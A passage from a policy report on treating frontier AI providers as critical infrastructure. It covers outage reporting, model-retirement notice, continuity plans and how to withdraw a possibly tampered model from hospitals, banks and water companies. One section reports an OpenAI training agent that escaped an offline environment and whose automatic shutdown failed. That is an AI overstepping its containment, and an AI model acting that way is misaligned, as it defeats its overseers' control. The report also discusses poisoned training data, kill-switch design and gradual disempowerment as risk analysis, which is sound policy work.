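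Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, expects frontier models to be covered eventually, either under a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. But he predicts that agencies would fight over who leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's report, prefers CISA for the lead role because it already leads eight sectors and works across the government.

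Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also believes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated as critical infrastructure. He is less sure about creating another sector for them, because the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. The Mercatus Center calls the whole framework unfit for regulating AI, because its boundaries are unclear and agencies and companies vary in their commitment to it.

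CISA may also be too weak to take on the job. It has lost roughly a third of its staff, and an industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game" (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). By November the White House had set up an AI task force, but CISA was absent from the public discussion of it. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA is also recruiting generalists instead of sector advisers (Geller, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, 2026). Generalists could move quickly between emergencies, but a new AI sector would probably need people who know how models fail.

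The government could avoid some of these problems by dealing with companies individually through ANCHOR-CI, the new system of advisory councils. CISA could invite the few AI providers that essential services depend on, without first deciding whether chip manufacturers and chatbot companies belong in the same sector.

### Could designation widen surveillance of critics?

A different objection is that designation would help AI companies and the police exchange information about the industry's opponents. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), an article in The American Prospect, cites unnamed sources who believe this would be designation's main effect. Another article in the same magazine quotes an Anthropic job advertisement that lists "activism" among the threats an employee would track, alongside terrorism and crime.

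Unnamed sources and a job advertisement don't establish a policy's main purpose, and companies can already report threats to the police without designation. Some threats are real. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against data centre equipment such as generators. But designation encourages companies and agencies to share information about threats, and people who oppose a data centre at a public meeting could be recorded in the same files as people who attack one.

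Congress or the agencies could limit this by barring the sharing of information about lawful protest. A provider could meet all the duties that would protect users from losing a model without collecting information about its critics.

### Five duties that would help users

The most useful duties would address the outages, silent degradation and withdrawals that users can't control. Some of these duties already apply to banks' suppliers, while others have precedents only in other industries.

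| Duty | Failures it helps with | Closest existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outage reports | Outages; silent degradation if the rules include it | DORA and UK rules for designated suppliers; ARI and the American Security Project for cyber incidents |
| Notice before a model changes or retires | Planned withdrawal; updates that make a service worse | Contract terms that DORA requires of financial firms |
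| Published reliability figures | Outages and silent degradation | In neither American proposal |
| Priority for emergency services | Partial outages and surges | In neither American proposal; some providers sell priority |
| Continuity plan for insolvency | Sudden withdrawal | UK rules on ending a designated supplier's service |

### Outage reports

American phone companies have to report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission. An outage generally qualifies if it lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes). Companies usually have two hours from discovering the outage to give notice, and 30 days to submit a final report. ChatGPT's 34-minute routing error would have met the threshold if it blocked about 26,500 people.

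Counting users could miss the most important failures, because a hospital's software might appear to the provider as a single customer. The phone rules address a similar problem by also covering outages that affect emergency call centres, even when few users are affected. AI rules could do the same for essential services that register with their provider. They should also cover silent degradation, with the deadline running from when the provider confirms that answers have got worse.

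Incident reports would help regulators find shared causes of failures. EU regulators can already do this in finance. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). After the outages of 3 September 2026, by contrast, nobody outside the companies could tell whether Claude and Grok had failed for the same reason.

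Reporting incidents would cost providers little. If each report took an engineer five days at £500 a day, a provider with 50 reportable incidents a year would spend £125,000. It would probably worry more about embarrassment or lawsuits. Regulators could keep the full reports confidential, as the American phone regulator generally does, and publish only the causes and lessons.

### Notice before a model changes or retires

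Makers of certain essential medicines in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration at least six months before they stop production, or as soon as they can if they can't give that much notice. The agency can't force a company to continue, but it can warn hospitals and look for other suppliers. AI models need a similar notice rule because customers often can't switch in a day.

DORA partly addresses this problem by regulating the customer. When a financial firm buys a service for a critical or important function, its contract must include notice periods and an adequate transition period if the contract ends. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a rural ambulance service probably has to accept the provider's standard ones. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which could leave an ambulance service that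 needs three months to install a replacement without one for about a month.

Longer notice costs money because the provider has to keep chips running for a model that few people still use. Suppose the 60 ambulance services together need two servers, which cost $30 an hour each. Running them for an extra 90 days would cost about $130,000, or $2,160 per service. The provider could reasonably charge the services for this.

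The duty needs an exception for dangerous flaws. If a provider discovers that a model is giving lethal medical advice, it shouldn't have to wait three months to change the model. The provider could still warn essential services immediately and tell them what had changed, so they could start their fallbacks. For ordinary updates, two weeks of access to the new version before the switch would let customers run their tests.

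### Published reliability figures

Power companies in the United States report how many minutes the average customer spends without electricity each year, and the government publishes each company's figures both with and without major storms. This means a company can't improve its record simply by reclassifying its worst days as major storms.

AI providers publish availability percentages on their status pages, but each decides what counts as an outage. A common standard should cover slow answers and refused requests. It should also include the longest single interruption, because a percentage doesn't show whether the downtime came all at once.

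Quality is harder to measure than availability. An independent laboratory could ask each model the same few thousand private questions every day and publish any sudden drop. This would probably catch a large fault, but general questions might not reveal that a model had become worse at reading ambulance calls, so users would still need to run their own tests. The extra cost to the provider would be slight, since it already records which requests fail.

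### Priority when capacity is short

The US Telecommunications Service Priority programme, which CISA runs, requires phone companies to repair and install lines for emergency services and other important users before they serve ordinary customers. An equivalent for AI would let an ambulance service's requests through while a provider turned others away. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell priority processing, so the technology exists, but they give priority to customers who pay for it rather than to those who would suffer most without it.

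Suppose a provider normally handles 100 requests a second, two of them from essential services, and a fault cuts its capacity to 60. If the provider refuses requests at random, 40% of those from essential services fail. If it serves essential services first, all of their requests succeed, and the refusal rate for everyone else rises only from 40% to about 41%.

The priority system stops working if too many customers qualify. If 70 of the 100 requests had priority, the provider would have to refuse one in seven of those even if it served nobody else. Governments would therefore have to approve individual uses, so that a hospital's emergency triage could qualify but its marketing could not.

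Software companies would also have to label requests they pass on for an emergency service, because the AI provider may see only the software company's name. The provider could then reserve some capacity for essential services that switch from a failed rival. This need may grow, since the American Security Project reports that only about 1% of data centre capacity is available. Priority can't help in a total outage, because there is no capacity to share.

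### Continuity after insolvency

When an energy supplier fails in Britain, the regulator can appoint another company to take over its customers. This kept homes supplied when around 30 suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022, although the National Audit Office estimated in 2022 that it would cost customers about £2.7 billion. Unlike a new energy supplier, which can deliver the same gas and electricity, a rival AI provider can't deliver the same model. Large banks are a closer precedent, because regulators require them to plan how to keep their vital services running while the rest of the business fails.

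An AI provider's plan could name a cloud company to run its most important models for a limited time, with money set aside to pay for it. Keeping a whole provider running would be difficult, since just one of Anthropic's computing contracts costs $41 million a day by the earlier estimate. But if essential services used 2% of that contract's capacity, running only those services for 90 days would cost about $74 million. A provider could hold this money in a separate fund or buy insurance to cover the cost.

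The cloud company would also need the model's weights and the software that runs them. An independent trustee could hold an encrypted copy and release it only after a court declared the provider insolvent. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so the duty would conflict somewhat with ARI's aim of protecting weights. The trustee would also need a way to withdraw the copy if the model proved dangerous, since a bankrupt company might have nobody left to fix the model.

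### Would designation protect the largest companies?

The fixed costs of oversight favour large companies. If oversight cost £5 million a year, a provider with £50 billion in revenue would pay 0.01% of its revenue, while one with £50 million would pay 10%. The smaller company might leave the market, and essential services would then have fewer substitutes. Customers might also treat designation as a mark of quality. British financial rules forbid a designated supplier from presenting its designation as an official endorsement.

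Regulators could reduce this problem by applying the expensive duties only where an essential service couldn't switch to a substitute in time. A small provider with no such customers would have to do little more than report outages. If it supplied all the country's ambulance services, it would need a continuity plan, but only for the model they used, and the government could share the cost.

The American proposals combine modest duties with substantial help, which creates a different risk. ARI also wants the lead agency to coordinate financing and faster permits for AI infrastructure. If most of this help went to established companies, it would give them an advantage over newcomers. The American Security Project argues instead that overlapping regulations already concentrate the market, and that a single federal framework would make it easier to build. Such a framework may help data centre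 companies, but it wouldn't necessarily make it easier for a hospital to change models.

Designation could also lead investors to expect a public rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might back the company's borrowing for chips, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other companies would take the place of any that failed. They probably would over a year or two, but the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and an ambulance service that can wait only four hours for a replacement would press the government to keep its provider operating.

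American financial regulation offers some evidence about which effect is stronger. After the 2008 crisis, regulators designated four large non-bank companies as important to the whole financial system, which brought stricter supervision. MetLife went to court and had its designation overturned in 2016. General Electric's finance arm sold much of its business and lost its designation the same year. Both companies evidently thought the burdens outweighed any benefit from an implied rescue. An AI designation with few burdens would be more attractive to large providers, and therefore more likely to protect them.

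A continuity plan can weaken the case for rescuing an AI provider by keeping the service running without the company. If the provider fails, its shareholders can lose their money while a cloud company runs the ambulance dispatch model for another 90 days. The government would then need to support only the model, not the company, until the ambulance services had replaced it.

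## Stopping an AI system that essential services rely on

Most of the duties described so far would help keep a service running. But a provider might discover that someone has tampered with a model, or that it gives dangerous answers, and the safest course could be to withdraw it at once. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the harm from interrupting essential services or the harm from leaving the model running.

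Under existing FCA guidance, British financial firms generally shouldn't stay within an impact tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to their clients or the financial system. A bank can therefore leave payments down past its tolerance rather than restart them on a model it doesn't trust. The guidance doesn't specify how strong the bank's suspicion has to be.

### A defect in a shared model

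Suppose an AI provider finds signs of tampering in a model's training data. Engineers need a week to find out whether the model gives harmful answers in some situations. Hospitals use the model to sort patients' messages, banks use it to screen payments, and water companies use it to install security patches.

Several people could order a withdrawal:

| Who orders it | What stops | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
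| AI provider | The model, for some or all customers | Can't recall copies that users have downloaded |
| Hospital, bank or water company | Its own use | Sees only its own evidence |
| Financial regulators under DORA | Financial firms' use of a designated supplier | A last resort, and only in finance |
| European Commission under the AI Act | Supply of the model in the EU | Probably too slow for the first day |
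| British minister under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Use by organisations the bill regulates | Only for national security |
| Court | Whatever the order covers | Someone has to bring a case |

The provider can act fastest and reach the most users. Let *p* be the chance that the defect is real, *D* the daily harm if it is real and the model keeps running, and *S* the daily harm from stopping. Stopping does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *S*/*D*. With invented figures:

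| Use | *D* | *S* | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital messages, with nurses ready to read them | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Fraud screening at banks that scrapped their old rules | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Patching at water companies that kept their engineers | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| All three together | 400 | 67 | 17% |

If the chance of a real defect is 10%, leaving the model on everywhere does 40 units of expected harm a day, and switching it off everywhere does 67. A provider that could only switch it off for everyone at once would leave it on. The hospitals and water companies could still stop using it themselves, but only if the provider told them about the possible defect.

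If the banks had kept their old rules, they might lose 6 units instead of 60 when the model is stopped, and the provider should withdraw it from everyone once the chance of a defect passed about 3%. Because the banks have no fallback, hospital patients can be left exposed to a suspect model.

Many services can also stop an AI system with little harm at first. The ambulance services in the earlier example can manage for four hours without their dispatch model, so they could switch it off for three hours while engineers investigate. This helps only if the engineers can learn something useful in that time.

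### Why an operator might keep a suspect system running

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, submitted written evidence to Parliament on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It argued that an operator without a fallback has an incentive to keep a compromised system running and hope the damage is mild, because switching it off would cause immediate and visible harm. The group considers this the most important weakness it found in the bill.

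The evidence that operators would keep a suspect AI system running is an argument about incentives and includes no documented case. Some operators have accepted a shutdown. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline closed its fuel pipeline in the eastern United States for about five days after a ransomware attack on its business computers, and many petrol stations ran dry. But Colonial knew it had been attacked. A hospital manager who saw only a 10% chance that something was wrong with an AI system would find it harder to justify a shutdown, especially since nobody would see the harm the shutdown had prevented.

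Section 43 of the bill would let a minister order a regulated organisation to remove, disable or modify equipment when a security compromise threatens national security. As PauseAI UK points out, the bill didn't require organisations to build a way to disable an AI system in advance, or to have a fallback for when they disable it. The group also objects that the minister must consult the organisation first "so far as it is reasonably practicable". This objection is weaker, since the wording seems to let a minister skip the consultation when there is no time for it.

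The group proposed an amendment that would require operators of essential services to be able to isolate their AI systems and keep vital functions going without them. Operators would also have to test both abilities periodically and report the results.

### Halting training and halting a public service

Stopping mechanisms need testing because they can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

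OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses* (2026). The pause lasted until 1 October and must have been expensive, but OpenAI bore most of the cost itself. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that these research environments are separate from the ones customers use. Nobody has reported that a hospital or bank lost a service.

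Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that in July OpenAI stopped its own staff from using a model after safety failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access. At this stage, between research and public use, employees lost a useful tool for a while, but the company could still decide on its own to stop using the model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A detailed summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the Control Room, a central system for research that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, the most advanced research models stop.

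Stopping a model whenever its stopping system fails makes sense in research, where an idle model harms few people outside the company. In a hospital, every such failure would take a working model offline, so ten hours of failures a year would mean ten hours without it. An essential service that has a fallback would do better to switch to it when the stopping system fails.

The 35 seconds also measure only how quickly the model stops. A hospital might need two hours to call in nurses to replace it. A provider that withdraws a model in public use should therefore alert essential services when it does so, or earlier if the withdrawal can safely wait.

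### Could AI become too costly to switch off?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government little by little, without any AI seizing power. Applied to essential services, the argument has four steps:

1. Competition pushes organisations to hand more of their work to AI.
2. The people and older systems that used to do the work disappear.
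3. Stopping the AI then causes more harm than any decision-maker will accept.
4. Institutions that no longer need people's labour or taxes pay less attention to what people want, so nobody can reverse the change.

Competition probably pushes organisations towards AI, but people still make most of the important decisions in the sectors for which there is good evidence. In British finance, for example, very few firms let AI agents act with little supervision. This could change within a few years.

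Fallbacks tend to disappear after people adopt a new technology, as Loran-C did after GPS became popular, but this isn't inevitable. Most exchanges and large trading firms kept their own atomic clocks. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can limit the disruption from stopping an AI system. They suggest judging control by whether an organisation could take the work back in practice, since a legal right to do so is little use if nobody remembers how.

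People often reply to the third step that competition preserves choice. A customer who can move to a rival can give up a dangerous model. For example, the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months while American forces were fighting Iran. This reply is good when the defect affects only one provider and its rivals have spare capacity.

The Pentagon replaced one company's AI with another's, but that doesn't show it could have managed without AI. Switching wouldn't help if the leading models had the same defect. Competition can also push companies to drop their human fallback. A bank that pays 40 people to stay in practice at working without AI has higher costs than a rival that dismissed such staff. Requiring every bank to keep a fallback would remove much of that disadvantage.

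The fourth step has the least evidence. Some governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes seem to be less accountable to their citizens, which makes the mechanism plausible. But Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, so the outcome also depends on institutions. A water company that can't run without AI still has to obey courts and regulators, which could order it to rebuild its manual controls within five years. The argument is a good reason to watch whether fallbacks are disappearing, but it doesn't show that the loss of control would be permanent.

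### Why widespread disruption is not an existential catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Even if every AI model failed and took payments, power and hospitals down for months, none of these would automatically follow. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and survivors could rebuild. Anyone who claims that such a failure would be existential has to explain what would prevent survivors from rebuilding.

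The paper separates the two parts of the claim. Let *p* now be the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens. The chance of reaching an existential outcome this way is:

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

With an invented *p* of 2% and *Q* of 95%, the result is 0.1%. Evidence about outages may help estimate *p*, but it is much less useful for estimating *Q*. The chance of gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has to be added separately.

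Dependence on AI could make a catastrophe more likely and harder to recover from, for example if engineers can no longer run a water works by hand. It could also delay the decision to stop a dangerous system. If officials hesitate for three days because hospitals rely on a compromised model, switching it off afterward won't undo the damage it has done to other systems. This delay is probably the most direct link between ordinary infrastructure planning and catastrophic risk, although it could lead to catastrophe only if the model were capable of that much harm.

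### Staged withdrawal

The provider of the suspect model could stop it immediately for the hospitals and water companies, and give the banks three days to prepare another way to approve payments. If the chance of a defect is 10%, this plan causes 17 units of expected harm a day until the banks are ready, compared with 40 for leaving the model on and 67 for stopping it everywhere.

A provider can also restrict what a model may do before removing it. The water companies' tool could keep recommending patches while engineers decide which to install. Once the investigation ends, the provider can restore access in stages, as happened for OpenAI's staff in July.

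Like priority access, staging requires software companies to label their requests by service. Staging is the wrong choice if attackers are already exploiting the defect, because three days may give them enough time.

### An older model held ready

A provider could keep an earlier version that customers have already tested, and switch to it if it withdraws the newer model. Finding machines for the earlier version should be easier than in an outage, because the withdrawal frees the chips that ran the newer one.

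In the earlier example, 60 ambulance services needed two servers at $30 an hour each. Running an old model on them all year would cost about $526,000, or $8,760 per service. Storing it and running it one day a month to check that it still works would cost about $17,000, or $288 per service. The cheaper option is enough if the provider can start the model within four hours.

An older version of the AI system can serve as a backup only if it doesn't share the defect. If tampered data went into both versions, switching to the older one won't help. The older version may also have security flaws that were fixed in the newer one. A model from another developer is less likely to share the defect but harder to switch to.

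### Limits on one model's share

Regulators could cap the share of an essential service that runs on any one model. The right cap depends on how much extra work the rest of the service can take on. If the rest of a payment system can handle 25% more than usual, no model should carry more than 20% of payments. If that model were stopped, the rest of the system could go from handling 80% of payments to handling all of them.

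Capping each model's share at a fifth of payments would require at least five suitable models, which may not exist, and some banks would have to use a worse one. Defects would also turn up more often. If each model has to be withdrawn once every ten years, a system with five would face a withdrawal about every two years, though each would affect only a fifth of payments. The cap must count underlying models, because five products with different names could all contain the same one.

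A cap works better for payments than for ambulances. A shopper may have a second card from another bank, but an ambulance service 200 miles away can't answer a local emergency call.

### Agreed emergency authority

The other measures work better if everyone already knows who can order a withdrawal. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of plans for specific emergencies. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority running the registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test them.

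Such a registry could reveal that 30 hospitals expect to use the same backup, or that a provider plans to withdraw a model in ten minutes while its customers need two hours. Mengesha expects organisations to underinvest in such preparation, as they may with backup clocks, so the proposal includes incentives. One is a bond that an organisation forfeits if it fails to act when its trigger is met. Because a bond might tempt organisations to choose triggers that are almost impossible to meet, the authority would need the power to reject those triggers.

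Governments can misuse a power to withdraw AI models, and courts have split over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. An emergency order to stop a system should therefore include written reasons and expire after a few days unless a court or an independent panel renews it. Operators who obey the order, or who stop a system early in good faith, should not face penalties for the resulting outage.

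Compensation could make operators more willing to report a defect. The British government pays farmers for healthy birds that it culls to control bird flu, partly to encourage them to report outbreaks early. Paying every organisation that has to stop using a model would reward those that never prepared, so the government could limit payments to organisations that had tested a fallback within the past year.
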